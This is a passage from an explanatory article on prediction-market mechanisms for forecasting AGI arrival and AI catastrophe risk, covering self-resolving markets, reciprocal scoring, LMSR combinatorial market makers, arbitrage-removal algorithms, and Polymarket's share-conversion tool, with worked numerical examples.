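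Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar in the future is worth less to them. But if AI makes new things possible, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may save more to afford them, which lowers the rate. The theory also holds only if people who expect extinction control enough money to affect a world market. If they are few or can't borrow much, the rate reflects everyone else's expectations.

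### Scoring without an outcome

Another approach pays forecasters before anyone knows the answer. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that has a small chance of ending after each forecast. The final forecast is then used in place of the outcome. Most earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the estimate toward the final forecast and lose money if they moved it away, while the last few receive a flat fee.

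If q is a trader's forecast, p is the one before it and r is the final one, the payment is:

b × [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

If b is $100, a trader who raises the estimate of extinction from 10 to 20 percent gains about $8.50 if the final forecast is 25 percent and loses about $3.70 if it is 10 percent. The payment arrives while everyone is alive, so the trader has a reason to raise an estimate that is too low. The market could also use shares, with each YES share paying the final probability in dollars instead of $1 or nothing.

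This could even restore arbitrage between extinction questions. Suppose one person makes the final forecast on both questions in the earlier table, and gives 7 percent for extinction from any cause and 6 percent for extinction from AI. The 95-cent pair then pays 7 + 94 cents, or $1.01. It pays at least $1 whenever the final forecast for extinction from any cause is at least as high as the one for extinction from AI. If different people make the two final forecasts, that order isn't guaranteed, and the pair could pay less than $1.

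Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders start from the same prior probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have seen, and that this evidence is independent between traders once the true answer is fixed. But people who disagree about AI extinction often interpret the same evidence differently. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) adds that the design assumes traders don't care about the outcome and that forecasts don't affect it. A high estimate of extinction risk might prompt governments to slow AI development, and some traders would want that. The final trader also sets everyone else's payments, so if 20 of 100 equally active traders want to push the estimate down, there is a 20 percent chance that one of them will set those payments.

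Manifold's *Self-resolving* page is more dismissive, calling self-resolving markets generally a bad idea because nothing ties the resolution to the question. It says many experiments have shown this. Srinivasan and colleagues use a random ending and flat fees to address some of the ways to cheat in simpler versions, but they regard empirical tests of their design as the most important next step.

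Reciprocal scoring uses panels of forecasters instead of a market. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with good records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. If the forecasters expect the other group to work carefully, their best strategy is to work out the answer themselves.

They acknowledge that forecasters might instead copy an expected bias, ignore evidence that the other group lacks, do little work or collude. Large groups make forecasters less likely to ignore evidence, because the other group probably has it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5 percent. But large groups don't help if everyone expects the others to repeat a well-known estimate.

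Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of elite forecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure covering the whole range of each forecast, accuracy prizes did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

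The result is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the answers of a separate elite panel, not those of a second group like their own. The panel members also knew they could win prizes for being right. On extinction, neither group could be rewarded for being right. Lehmann considers the evidence for such methods too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, although one study found that scoring people against a combined estimate improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as scoring them against the truth.

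In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose reciprocal scoring for existential risks. They argue that even modest improvements that only help with planning one to five years ahead could be very valuable because so many lives are at stake. Forecasters could also use the method to estimate which lesser disasters or warning signs are most informative about the risk of extinction, and ordinary markets could then price those events.

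## Combinatorial markets that compute every price together

In a combinatorial market, a single automated market maker sets the prices of all the linked questions from one joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of answers. Because one distribution produces all the prices, they offer no arbitrage, and the market doesn't need somebody to notice a conflict and trade on it, as every correction described so far does. A trade on one question can immediately change the prices of the others. The designer's pricing rule and the trader's choice of bet determine which prices move.

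### One table for every outcome

Suppose traders can bet on whether AGI will arrive by 2040 and whether AI will cause a catastrophe by then, and assume again that they would survive a catastrophe and collect their winnings. The starting probabilities are 60 percent for AGI, 10 percent for catastrophe given AGI, and 1 percent for catastrophe given no AGI. The market maker stores four numbers: 6 percent for AGI with catastrophe, 54 percent for AGI without it, 0.4 percent for catastrophe without AGI, and 39.6 percent for neither. It gets every other price by adding these up, so a bet on catastrophe costs 6 + 0.4, or 6.4 cents.

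The LMSR extends easily from two outcomes to any number, N. If q1 to qN are the numbers of shares sold in each outcome, the cost function and the price of outcome i are

C = b ln(exp(q1/b) + … + exp(qN/b))

pi = exp(qi/b) / (exp(q1/b) + … + exp(qN/b))

A YES share on catastrophe is one share in each of the two outcomes that include it. The formulas also give a simple rule for how any trade changes the table:

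new probability of an outcome = old probability × exp(trader's profit in that outcome / b)

A trade raises the market's probability for outcomes where the trader would profit, lowers it for outcomes where the trader would lose, and leaves it unchanged for outcomes where the trader would break even.

The sponsor's loss is still limited to b ln N for N equally likely outcomes. Since n yes-or-no questions have 2^n combinations of answers, the limit is n × b ln 2, which is n times the limit for one question. With b at 100, the sponsor could lose up to about $69 on each of ten separate markets, or $693 in total. The sponsor could also lose up to $693 on one joint market for the same ten questions, but that market prices all 1,024 combinations.

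Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) write in *ParlayMarket* that the worst-case loss of a naive combinatorial market maker grows exponentially with the number of events. This is true of an exchange that funds a separate market for each combination, but not of a single LMSR on the joint outcomes. With ten events, there are 1,023 possible bets that every event in a chosen set of one or more will happen, and separate markets on all of these could lose about $71,000 in total.

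When the outcomes don't start equally likely, the sponsor's loss depends on which one happens. In the AGI example, the sponsor could lose $552 if catastrophe comes without AGI, because that outcome started at only 0.4 percent. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) shows that the average loss, weighted by the starting probabilities, is at most b times their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the four outcomes this is $89, compared with $91 for separate markets on AGI and catastrophe. The joint market costs slightly less because knowing whether AGI arrives helps predict catastrophe.

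### Two ways to raise the risk to 12.4 percent

Suppose a trader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12.4 percent. The trader could bet on catastrophe given AGI, raising that price from 10 to 20 percent, or buy ordinary YES shares on catastrophe until they cost 12.4 cents. If b is 100, the two bets have these effects:

| Outcome | Start | After the conditional bet | Trader's profit | After the direct bet | Trader's profit |
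|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and catastrophe | 6.0% | 12.0% | $69.31 | 11.6% | $66.14 |
| AGI, no catastrophe | 54.0% | 48.0% | −$11.78 | 50.5% | −$6.62 |
| Catastrophe, no AGI | 0.4% | 0.4% | $0 | 0.8% | $66.14 |
| Neither | 39.6% | 39.6% | $0 | 37.1% | −$6.62 |

The market would then display these prices:

| | Start | After the conditional bet | After the direct bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 60% | 60% | 62.2% |
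| Catastrophe given AGI | 10% | 20% | 18.7% |
| Catastrophe given no AGI | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Catastrophe | 6.4% | 12.4% | 12.4% |

The direct bet multiplies the probabilities of both catastrophe outcomes by about 1.94 and shrinks the other two by about 6 percent. Almost 94 percent of the catastrophe probability was in the outcome with AGI, so the probability of AGI gains 5.6 points there and loses only 3.5 in the outcome with AGI but no catastrophe. This change is reasonable if the trader has learned only that catastrophe is more likely than the market price implied, but less so if the trader has studied what AGI would do and knows nothing about when it will arrive.

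A third way to reach 12.4 percent is to raise the probability of catastrophe given no AGI from 1 to 16 percent. Betting on AGI alone could not raise the price to 12.4 cents, since catastrophe would cost only 10 cents even if AGI were certain. The same p(doom) can therefore go with quite different prices on the linked questions.

Traders may not choose the bet that matches their opinion. The direct bet risks $6.62 and the conditional one $11.78, so a trader who cares only about the overall catastrophe price has a reason to pick the direct bet, which also moves the AGI price. Traders who still believe AGI should be at 60 percent can then sell it back down from 62.2 percent. Their sales don't change the two conditional prices, but they lower the catastrophe price to 12.0 percent.

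### Why the conditional bet leaves AGI alone

The first case illustrates a theorem Hanson published in 2007. Under the LMSR, a bet on A given B never changes the probability of B. The bettor breaks even if B doesn't happen, so the outcomes without B keep their probabilities and their total doesn't change. For any third event C, the bet also preserves the probability of C given both A and B, given B without A, and given that B doesn't happen.

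A second theorem shows that only the logarithmic rule has this property when there are at least three outcomes. Suppose instead that a quadratic market maker covers the same four outcomes. It adds points to one outcome and takes them from another, then shifts every outcome by the same number of points to restore the total to 100 percent, stopping any that reach zero. If a trader raised the price of catastrophe given AGI to 20 percent, the price of AGI would rise from 60 to 62.7 percent and the price of catastrophe without AGI would fall from 0.4 percent to zero, even though the trader has no money at stake on whether AGI arrives.

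Hanson wanted people to be able to change the estimates they know about with as few unintended changes to other estimates as possible. He argued that a bet on A given B should count as evidence about how A depends on B, not about how likely B is. An AI safety researcher could then bet on what AGI would do without having to forecast computer chip production.

His second reason concerns events that are related only through other events. People often find it hard to state probabilities, but they can quickly say that one event is irrelevant to another once they know a third. For example, traders might think that a treaty to pause AI development affects the risk of catastrophe only by making AGI less likely. If the market's probabilities reflect this, a bet that AGI is unlikely given a treaty lowers the catastrophe estimate without creating a direct link between the treaty and catastrophe. Under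 other rules, somebody might have to repair such relationships after each trade.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the AGI price should stay where it is. Someone who raises the price of catastrophe given AGI may have seen evidence of rapid progress that also makes AGI more likely. Under the LMSR, the AGI price reflects that evidence only if that person or another trader places a second bet.

### What coherent pricing requires

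The LMSR is one of many rules that keep prices coherent. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, worked out what all such rules have in common, starting from five conditions:

- A purchase costs the same whether the trader makes it all at once or in pieces.
- Every share always has a definite price for a very small trade.
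- Buying a set of shares never lowers its price.
- No trade guarantees a profit.
- Traders with enough money can move the prices as close as they like to any coherent set of beliefs.

They proved that a market maker meeting these conditions must use a convex cost function, so each further share of the same kind costs at least as much as the last. They also proved that the prices it can reach are exactly the weighted averages of the possible payoffs, though it may only approach extremes such as 0 and 100 percent.

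In the date ladder, a share on AGI by 2028 and a share on AGI by 2031 can both pay $1, both pay nothing, or pay $1 only on the 2031 share. On a graph with one share's price on each axis, these payoffs are three points, and their weighted averages fill a triangle in which the 2028 price never exceeds the 2031 price. The incoherent prices from the earlier example, 59 cents for 2028 and 46 cents for 2031, lie outside the triangle. The theorem gives the familiar rule for two dates, but it also applies to sets of questions whose constraints are too complicated to work out one at a time.

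The designer still has a choice of rule. In Abernethy and colleagues' method, the cost function is

C(q) = the largest value of x·q − R(x)

where q lists the shares sold, x ranges over the coherent price lists, and x·q is the value of those shares at prices x. R can be any strictly convex function, and the x that gives the largest value is the list of prices that the market quotes. Some choices of R give the LMSR and others give quadratic rules. For example, suppose AGI costs 30 cents for 2028 and 46 for 2031, and a trader buys 2028 shares until they cost 59 cents:

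| | AGI by 2028 | AGI by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 46% |
| After the trade, LMSR on the three outcomes | 59% | 68.4% |
| After the trade, quadratic rule on the two shares | 59% | 59% |

When a trader raises the 2028 price, the LMSR preserves the 23 percent chance that AGI arrives in 2029, 2030 or 2031 if it hasn't arrived before, so the 2031 price rises from the start. The quadratic rule leaves the 2031 price at 46 percent until the 2028 price reaches it, then moves both together, much as arbitrage between separate markets would. If the trader instead raises the 2031 price to 59 percent, the LMSR lifts the 2028 price to 38.5 percent, while the quadratic rule leaves it at 30 percent.

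All these prices are coherent, and they differ for reasons unrelated to evidence about AI. If a trader who expects a breakthrough in 2030 buys the 2031 share in the LMSR market, the purchase also raises the 2028 price. A bet on AGI by 2031, conditional on no AGI by 2028, expresses the trader's view better and leaves the 2028 price unchanged.

An earlier version of the work, *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010), explains that the sponsor's minimum worst-case loss grows in proportion to the market's depth, so a sponsor who wants prices that are hard to move has to risk more money. Refusing to quote extreme prices would make the potential loss unlimited. If a contract paying $1 in a catastrophe could never cost more than 50 cents, traders who became certain of the catastrophe could keep buying at a profit of at least 50 cents per contract.

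Abernethy and colleagues proved that if one convex cost function sets all the prices, and the prices start out coherent, letting them become incoherent later doesn't raise the limit on the sponsor's loss. The traders who pushed the prices out of line have already paid for the arbitrage profit. This result eases one concern Hanson raised on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he warned that large inconsistencies can expose a market to large losses to clever traders and hinder the pooling of information.

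*Non-Convex Market Makers* (Cotton, 2026) separates two of the five conditions: that prices allow no arbitrage, and that buying never lowers a price. Convexity of the cost function comes from the second condition, since ruling out arbitrage doesn't by itself require it. Without the second condition, a market maker could remain free of arbitrage while quoting a lower price for catastrophe after people bought shares in it, so coherence alone doesn't make prices respond sensibly to what traders know.

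### Too many combinations

The table for AGI and catastrophe has four entries, but each further yes-or-no question can double its size. Twenty questions have about a million combinations, thirty have a billion, and fifty have more than a quadrillion. In 2003, Hanson put the practical limit for exact tables at around thirty questions. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only ten more. In the simplest version, to make sure traders can pay, the market also needs an equally large table for each of them, listing what they would win or lose in every combination.

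Logical links reduce the number of combinations. A date ladder with ten dates has only 11 possible outcomes instead of 1,024. A market on six such ladders, for six AI milestones, would have about 1.8 million combinations, which is easy to store. A market on ten ladders would have about 26 billion.

A cleverer program might avoid the table by storing only the bets people have made and calculating prices from them. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen and colleagues proved that calculating these prices is #P-hard for several natural kinds of bet. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems that count the solutions to a puzzle, where any single solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in that class. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, and computer scientists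 widely believe that no fast method works in every case.

One of their proofs concerns bets that at least one of two things is true. To see how it works, suppose a market covers AGI, a treaty and a catastrophe, with all eight combinations equally likely and b set to 100. A trader buys 208 shares in "AGI or a treaty" and then 208 shares in "no AGI, or a catastrophe".

Each combination starts with a weight of 1. Because 208 is approximately 100 ln 8, each purchase multiplies by 8 the weight of every combination in which it pays. The four combinations that satisfy both statements end up with a weight of 64 each, and the other four, which satisfy only one, end up with 8 each. The total is 288, and dividing it by 64 and rounding down gives 4, the number of combinations that satisfy both statements.

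The trader can work out this total from the cost of the two purchases, which is $358.35, or 100 ln(288/8). A program that can price the orders can therefore count the solutions.

The same method works for n questions and any number of such statements if each purchase multiplies the weights of the combinations that satisfy its statement by 2^n. The combinations that fail at least one statement then weigh less in total than a single combination that satisfies them all. With a hundred questions and several hundred statements, no known method can always count the satisfying combinations quickly, so none can always compute exact prices quickly either.

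Chen and colleagues proved the same for bets that two events will both happen, such as "AGI and a treaty", and for bets on rankings, such as "horse A beats horse B". A market on the order in which ten AI companies reach a milestone would have 3.6 million possible rankings, and one with twenty companies would have more than two quintillion.

These results apply to the hardest cases. Some sets of questions, such as how far each team will advance in a knockout tournament, have a structure that makes exact prices easy to calculate. For others, designers can approximate the prices or limit which bets people can make.

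### Who chooses the questions and who trades

Even with unlimited computing power, someone has to decide what the market covers. In Hanson's design, sponsors choose the questions, the starting distribution and the subsidy. An early example was the Policy Analysis Market, which the US military research agency DARPA began funding in 2001. As Overcoming Bias' *At Loooooong Last* recounts, it was to cover military activity, political instability and economic growth, among other things, in eight nations each quarter, which required about a hundred basic questions. Traders would also have forecast combinations, such as how withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

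The starting distribution affects how later trades spread. Suppose the designer of the AI market had started with the same 60 percent for AGI and 6.4 percent for catastrophe, but treated the two as independent. A direct bet raising catastrophe to 12.4 percent would have left AGI at 60 percent and raised catastrophe given AGI to 12.4 percent, not 18.7. If a sponsor starts with every combination equally likely, all the questions are independent, and a bet on one doesn't move the others until somebody bets on how they are related.

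According to Hanson, sponsors minimize their expected loss by setting starting prices that match their honest beliefs, and traders can profit by correcting any mistakes. But this correction works only if some traders have opinions about how the questions are related. Abernethy and colleagues note that people are notoriously bad at judging the probabilities of many individually unlikely outcomes. Chen and colleagues say that combinatorial betting divides traders' attention among an exponential number of outcomes, which makes it even harder to find someone to trade with.

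Hanson replies that an automated market maker needs only one person who knows something. In an order book, an expert known to be better informed may find nobody willing to take the other side of a trade, but the LMSR always takes it. With many traders it works like an ordinary market, and with one trader it works like a scoring rule that pays a single forecaster for accuracy. Hanson says in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that this lets a few traders manage an entire space of forecasts.

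Those traders also don't have to think about the whole joint distribution. A post on Overcoming Bias describes a planned system in which users can edit an estimate or assume that an event will happen. An edit updates every other estimate by Bayes' rule, and an assumption makes every displayed estimate conditional on it. In the AI market, a user who assumes AGI and then changes catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent makes the conditional bet, while one who changes it from 6.4 to 12.4 percent without assuming anything makes the direct bet. Whether the AGI price moves may therefore depend on whether the user remembered to assume AGI before editing.

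This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will be able to trade, but trading may still not be worthwhile. With b at 100, a trader who correctly raises the probability of catastrophe given AGI from 10 to 20 percent earns an average of $2.66, which pays for very little research. Raising b to 10,000 would increase this to $266, but would also raise the limit on the sponsor's average loss from $89 to about $8,900. If only one person trades, nobody else corrects their mistakes, and the market maker spreads a mistake about one question to every linked question.

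Hanson has proposed a combinatorial market for the distant future. In a comment reproduced in Midas Oracle's *Predictalot is what is called a combinatorial prediction market*, he suggests that it cover when important technologies will arrive, along with future population, wealth and mortality. The money behind each bet would be held in investments that pay competitive returns. That would remove much of the settlement discount on a question such as AGI by 2040, but winning a bet on human extinction would still be worthless because no one would be alive to spend the money.

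## Approximate designs and what exchanges enforce today

Exact prices can take too long to compute in a market as large as the one Hanson proposed. Matching traders with each other wouldn't avoid the problem because, as Chen and colleagues note, finding compatible trades among orders on combinations is also computationally hard. Designers have therefore settled for approximations, which either leave some contradictions between prices or limit the relationships between questions that prices can represent.

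Predictalot, Yahoo's play-money game on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, estimated each price from a random sample of the ways the tournament could go. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, report that it drew one sample for the quote and another for the trade, to prevent easy arbitrage. Some trades therefore went through at prices very different from the quoted ones.

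### A market maker that arbitrages its own prices

*A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) proposed keeping a separate LMSR for each small group of questions, which makes every price quick to calculate. After each trade, the program checks for prices that contradict each other. If it finds a set of shares that costs less than its guaranteed payout, it buys the set from itself until the contradiction disappears.

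In the AGI date ladder, YES on 2031 costs 46 cents and NO on 2028 costs 41 cents, and together they pay at least $1. If b is 100 in both markets, the market maker buys about 26 of each, which moves both dates to 52.5 percent. An outside arbitrageur would have moved the prices to the same place and kept a guaranteed profit of $1.71, but here the sponsor keeps it. Dudík and colleagues proved that every such gain lowers the limit on the sponsor's loss. Traders also no longer earn money for spotting contradictions, so more of the subsidy can go to people who know something about AI.

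The program creates combinations when somebody asks for them. It starts the price of "AGI and catastrophe" at the product of the two separate prices, as if the events were independent. It also adds constraints, such as requiring the prices of "AGI and catastrophe" and "AGI without catastrophe" to add up to the price of AGI. The sponsor can limit its losses by giving complicated combinations a lower b. But then, when a combination contradicts the simpler questions, its price moves the most, whether or not it was the wrong one.

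Longer combinations have more constraints than the program can list. Suppose companies A, B and C have a 30, 25 and 20 percent chance of announcing AGI before 2030. The chance that both companies in a pair announce it is 15 percent for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 10 for B and C. A share that pays if at least one company announces AGI should then cost between 40 and 48 cents:

- The lower limit comes from A and B alone, since the chance that at least one of them announces is 30 + 25 − 15, or 40 percent.
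- The upper limit is the sum of the three single chances minus the two largest pair chances, or 75 − 15 − 12.

If the share cost 55 cents, the market maker would sell it, buy the three single-company shares and sell the shares on the pairs A–B and A–C. These trades bring in 7 cents and can't lose money later. Using all three companies for the lower limit would give only 38 cents (75 − 37), so the program has to work out which group gives the strictest limit. With many events there are too many groups to check, so it searches for a badly violated constraint and adds it to its list. This is the constraint generation in the paper's title. The search can miss some contradictions, so traders may still find arbitrage.

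Dudík and colleagues simulated the design with survey forecasts of the 2008 US election, treating each forecast as a trader with a fixed budget. When the budgets were large, traders often pushed prices to extremes, and the market maker earned enough from correcting those prices to finish with a profit.

*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes a live version, a play-money game called WiseQ that ran for seven weeks before the 2012 election. The program calculated prices and removed arbitrage in separate processes, so traders could get a quote without waiting for the corrections. 437 people made 3,137 trades on 514 predictions, 261 of which had only one buyer. In an order book, many of those buyers would probably have found no seller.

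WiseQ priced 17,222 possible shares, and the prices had to satisfy 20,983 constraints. The program wrote almost all of these constraints when it created a question, so mostly fairly simple rules linked the prices. The search for violations added only 261 constraints, most of them on election night as results came in. The market also gave estimates that separate markets on each state can't provide. On the morning after the first debate, it gave Obama a more than 90 percent chance of winning the presidency if he won Ohio, and Romney a 41 percent chance if Romney won Ohio.

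### Finding the nearest coherent prices

Kroer and colleagues designed a market maker that can remove all the arbitrage. It uses an integer-programming solver, which finds the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Here each of those quantities is 1 for YES or 0 for NO, and the designer describes the possible outcomes with a few rules instead of listing them.

Suppose that companies A, B and C will all reach AGI eventually, at different times. Three separate LMSR markets, each with a b of 100, give these prices:

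- A reaches AGI before B: 80 percent
- B reaches AGI before C: 75 percent
- C reaches AGI before A: 70 percent

Any two of these prices are compatible, so a program that compares questions in pairs would find nothing wrong. But the three statements can't all be true, since A would have to come both before and after C. At most two are true, so the prices should total no more than 200 percent, but they total 225 percent. The statements can't all be false either, so the designer gives the solver the single rule that one or two of them are true.

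The program then works in four steps:

1. For each statement, the solver looks for a possible outcome in which it is true and one in which it is false. The orders B-C-A and A-C-B are enough here, because each statement is true in one and false in the other.
2. The program considers every weighted mixture of the orders found so far. It chooses the mixture whose prices are closest to the market's.
3. The solver finds the order that would bring the mixture closer to the market's prices most rapidly. The program adds it and returns to the second step.
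4. When little improvement remains, the market maker buys the shares that move its prices to those of the mixture.

Kroer and colleagues measure closeness by how much a trader who believed the new prices would expect to earn by moving the market to them. For separate LMSR markets with old prices p and new prices m, this is

distance = b × the sum over all questions of [m ln(m/p) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − p))]

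The example takes three rounds, leaving out a technical adjustment that keeps prices away from 0 and 100 percent:

| Round | Orders in the mixture | A before B | B before C | C before A | Order the solver adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | | 80% | 75% | 70% | |
| 1 | B-C-A, A-C-B | 45.4% | 54.6% | 54.6% | A-B-C |
| 2 | The same and A-B-C | 56.7% | 75.0% | 43.3% | C-A-B |
| 3 | The same and C-A-B | 72.6% | 66.6% | 60.8% | None needed |

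To reach the final prices, the market maker buys about 41 NO shares on each statement for $35.70 in total. At least one statement is false, so the shares pay at least $40.95. The guaranteed profit of just over $5.25 equals the distance between the old and new prices, and Kroer and colleagues show that no other trade could guarantee more. If a new order interrupted the program after either of the first two rounds, the program would leave the prices unchanged, because moving them to those mixtures could lose money.

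All three prices fall by the same amount in log-odds because the markets are equally liquid. If the trader who set the 70 percent price had made a mistake, the method would still lower the other two prices.

Kroer and colleagues tested the method on 63,689 of Predictalot's bets. The tournament's 63 games had about nine quintillion possible outcomes, and the researchers gave the program up to 30 minutes for each projection, their term for moving prices to the nearest coherent ones. No projection finished until 45 games had been played, when at most 262,144 combinations of results remained. Until then, the market depended mainly on constraints like those in Dudík and colleagues' design. Prices became more accurate once the projections worked.

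While looking for possible outcomes in the first step, the solver also finds questions that earlier results have already decided, and this part of the method was fast from the start. If A beats B and B beats C, the solver can settle "C before A" as NO without waiting for anyone to trade.

A basketball tournament gets simpler every few days as games are played, but questions about AGI and its effects may stay open for decades. A large AI market might therefore have to run for many years before the projections finished, although more computing power would help.

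### Networks of related questions

A market can also avoid the full table by using a Bayesian network, which links each question only to the questions that directly affect it. The program stores each question's probability for every combination of answers to the questions that affect it. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that used such a network to calculate exact LMSR prices for a tournament quickly.

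In the earlier example, a treaty affects catastrophe only by making AGI less likely. The chance of a treaty is 20 percent, and the chance of AGI is 30 percent with a treaty and 67.5 percent without one. The chance of catastrophe is still 10 percent with AGI and 1 percent without it. These five numbers determine the probabilities of all eight combinations of outcomes, which give AGI an overall chance of 60 percent and catastrophe 6.4 percent. If governments sign the treaty, the AGI price falls to 30 percent and the catastrophe price to 3.7 percent without anyone having to trade on either question.

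The saving is much larger with more questions. Thirty questions in a chain, each directly affected only by the one before it, need 59 numbers, compared with about a billion for the full table. But a question with 20 direct influences needs more than a million numbers of its own. The network also limits which bets the market can take. A bet on catastrophe given a treaty would create a direct link between them, so the program would have to refuse it, or add the link and do more work on every later trade.

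DAGGRE and its successor SciCast, two forecasting projects at George Mason University, used Bayesian networks in combinatorial markets. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid for both. DAGGRE covered world events, while SciCast had hundreds of questions on science and technology. SciCast closed in 2015 after its funding ended.

### Learning the links from bets

In a Bayesian network, somebody has to decide which questions affect each other. Rana and colleagues designed ParlayMarket to learn this from people's bets on combinations, which gamblers call parlays. It stores one number for each question and one for each pair, or 210 numbers for 20 questions. The probability of a combination of answers is proportional to

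exp(the sum of θ for each event that happens + the sum of W for each pair of events that both happen)

W measures how strongly two events are related. In the earlier example, the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 99 without AGI and 1 to 9 with it. AGI multiplies the odds by 11, so W is ln 11, or about 2.4. If the two events were independent, W would be zero.

The program treats each trade as evidence that its price was wrong, and adjusts all its estimates slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If a trader pays more than the current price for "AGI and catastrophe", the program raises its estimates of how likely each event is and how strongly the two are linked. Every other price that depends on those estimates changes too.

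Rana and colleagues proved that if traders are well informed, prices approach the best estimate a model of this form can give, apart from some remaining noise. The sponsor's expected loss from learning the links grows no faster than the square of the number of questions. No design can avoid this growth in the worst case, because the market may have to pay traders to reveal how each pair of questions is related, and the number of pairs grows at the same rate. However, the proof applies only if people trade every possible combination equally often, which is unlikely on a real exchange.

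The design also needs many bets on combinations. In simulations with four to nine events, it lost less than any other design except one that was given the true probabilities. When traders could bet only on single events, it lost more than all the others. A market on AI with few bets on combinations would have the same problem.

Storing only pairs also limits what the program can learn. A treaty might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives and make no difference if it doesn't, but in this model the treaty must multiply the odds of catastrophe by the same factor in both cases. The model also doesn't enforce logical links. It could give some probability to AGI arriving by 2028 but not by 2031, and its prices would then be coherent only if that impossible combination could happen. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that logical rules, including the rule that only one of several outcomes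 can happen, need a separate program.

They also tested the design on Kalshi's basketball markets for March 7, 2026, which included 732 separate questions on six games and 5,918 combinations. The program replayed the combination bets that people had made that day. In one version it only quoted prices for combinations and could turn down trades, and in the other it ran the whole market. The Sharpe ratio in this table is the average profit relative to how much profits vary:

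| Who set the prices | Trades accepted | Profit | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's actual market makers | 5,436 | $244,191 | 0.72 |
| ParlayMarket, combinations only | 3,973 | $113,985 | 1.00 |
| ParlayMarket, whole market | 5,436 | $158,578 | 0.71 |

The version that quoted only combinations earned less than half as much as the actual market makers, but its profits were steadier. This supports the design only modestly, because the test covers a single day and traders might have bet differently at different prices. The profits also don't show that the probabilities were right, because a market maker can profit by overcharging.

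### Polymarket's conversion of NO shares

Large exchanges have not adopted any of these designs for their main markets. They mostly leave linked questions in separate order books, although some make certain kinds of arbitrage easier. In November 2023, Polymarket introduced a conversion tool for sets of questions in which exactly one outcome will happen. It lets a trader exchange NO shares on some outcomes for cash and YES shares on the others.

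For example, suppose that A, B and C are the only companies that could have the top-ranked AI model at the end of the year. NO on A and NO on B together pay the same as $1 and a YES share on C:

| Company with the top model | NO on A pays | NO on B pays | Total for both | $1 plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

If the YES prices are 45, 40 and 20 cents, they add up to $1.05. A trader can buy NO on A for 55 cents and NO on B for 60 cents, convert them into $1 and a YES share on C, and sell that share for 20 cents. This turns $1.15 into $1.20 without waiting for the end of the year. These trades push all three YES prices down.

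If the YES prices are instead 40, 35 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents, but Polymarket has no tool for exchanging them for the dollar they are certain to pay. The trader has to hold them until the question resolves, or hope that the prices rise sooner. On this reasoning, sets of YES shares should be too cheap more often than too expensive.

Gebele and colleagues found this pattern in their sample of Polymarket's order books from April and May 2026. They counted 2,098 cases in which YES shares were too cheap compared with NO shares, a mispricing for which traders have no conversion tool. They counted only 36 cases of the opposite mispricing, for which traders do have one. They could measure the duration of only five gaps of this second kind, too few to tell reliably whether conversion closes gaps faster.

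In Polymarket's older markets, which used an automated market maker and had no conversion tool, violations on the two sides were about equally common. We would expect this if the conversion tool caused the difference between the two periods. But Gebele and colleagues stress that the comparison is not a test of cause and effect, because the periods also differed in trading volume, liquidity and pricing method.

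The profits mentioned earlier also suggest that conversion matters. Traders made $1.086 million through conversion, compared with $32,283 from sets held until resolution. The conversion figure includes estimated values for shares that traders kept after converting. It leaves out $381,748 that three accounts made within seven minutes in December 2025, because the trades looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary arbitrage.

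Ten accounts made about three quarters of the conversion profit. The median profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, which may be a sign of growing competition. Of the profit from complete sets, $14,445 came from sets of NO shares that traders could have converted but kept, perhaps because the questions were about to resolve.

Gebele and colleagues also built a prototype that converts YES shares into NO shares, using slightly more computation than the existing tool. It would need a final list of possible outcomes, because Polymarket sometimes includes unused placeholders in a set, and a NO share on an outcome that can't happen is worth $1. Creating such shares from nothing would give money away. A market on AI companies could have this problem if the exchange included placeholders for companies that don't exist yet.

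Date ladders don't qualify for conversion, because "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2031" can both resolve YES. Separate questions on AGI and catastrophe don't qualify either.

### Collateral return on Kalshi

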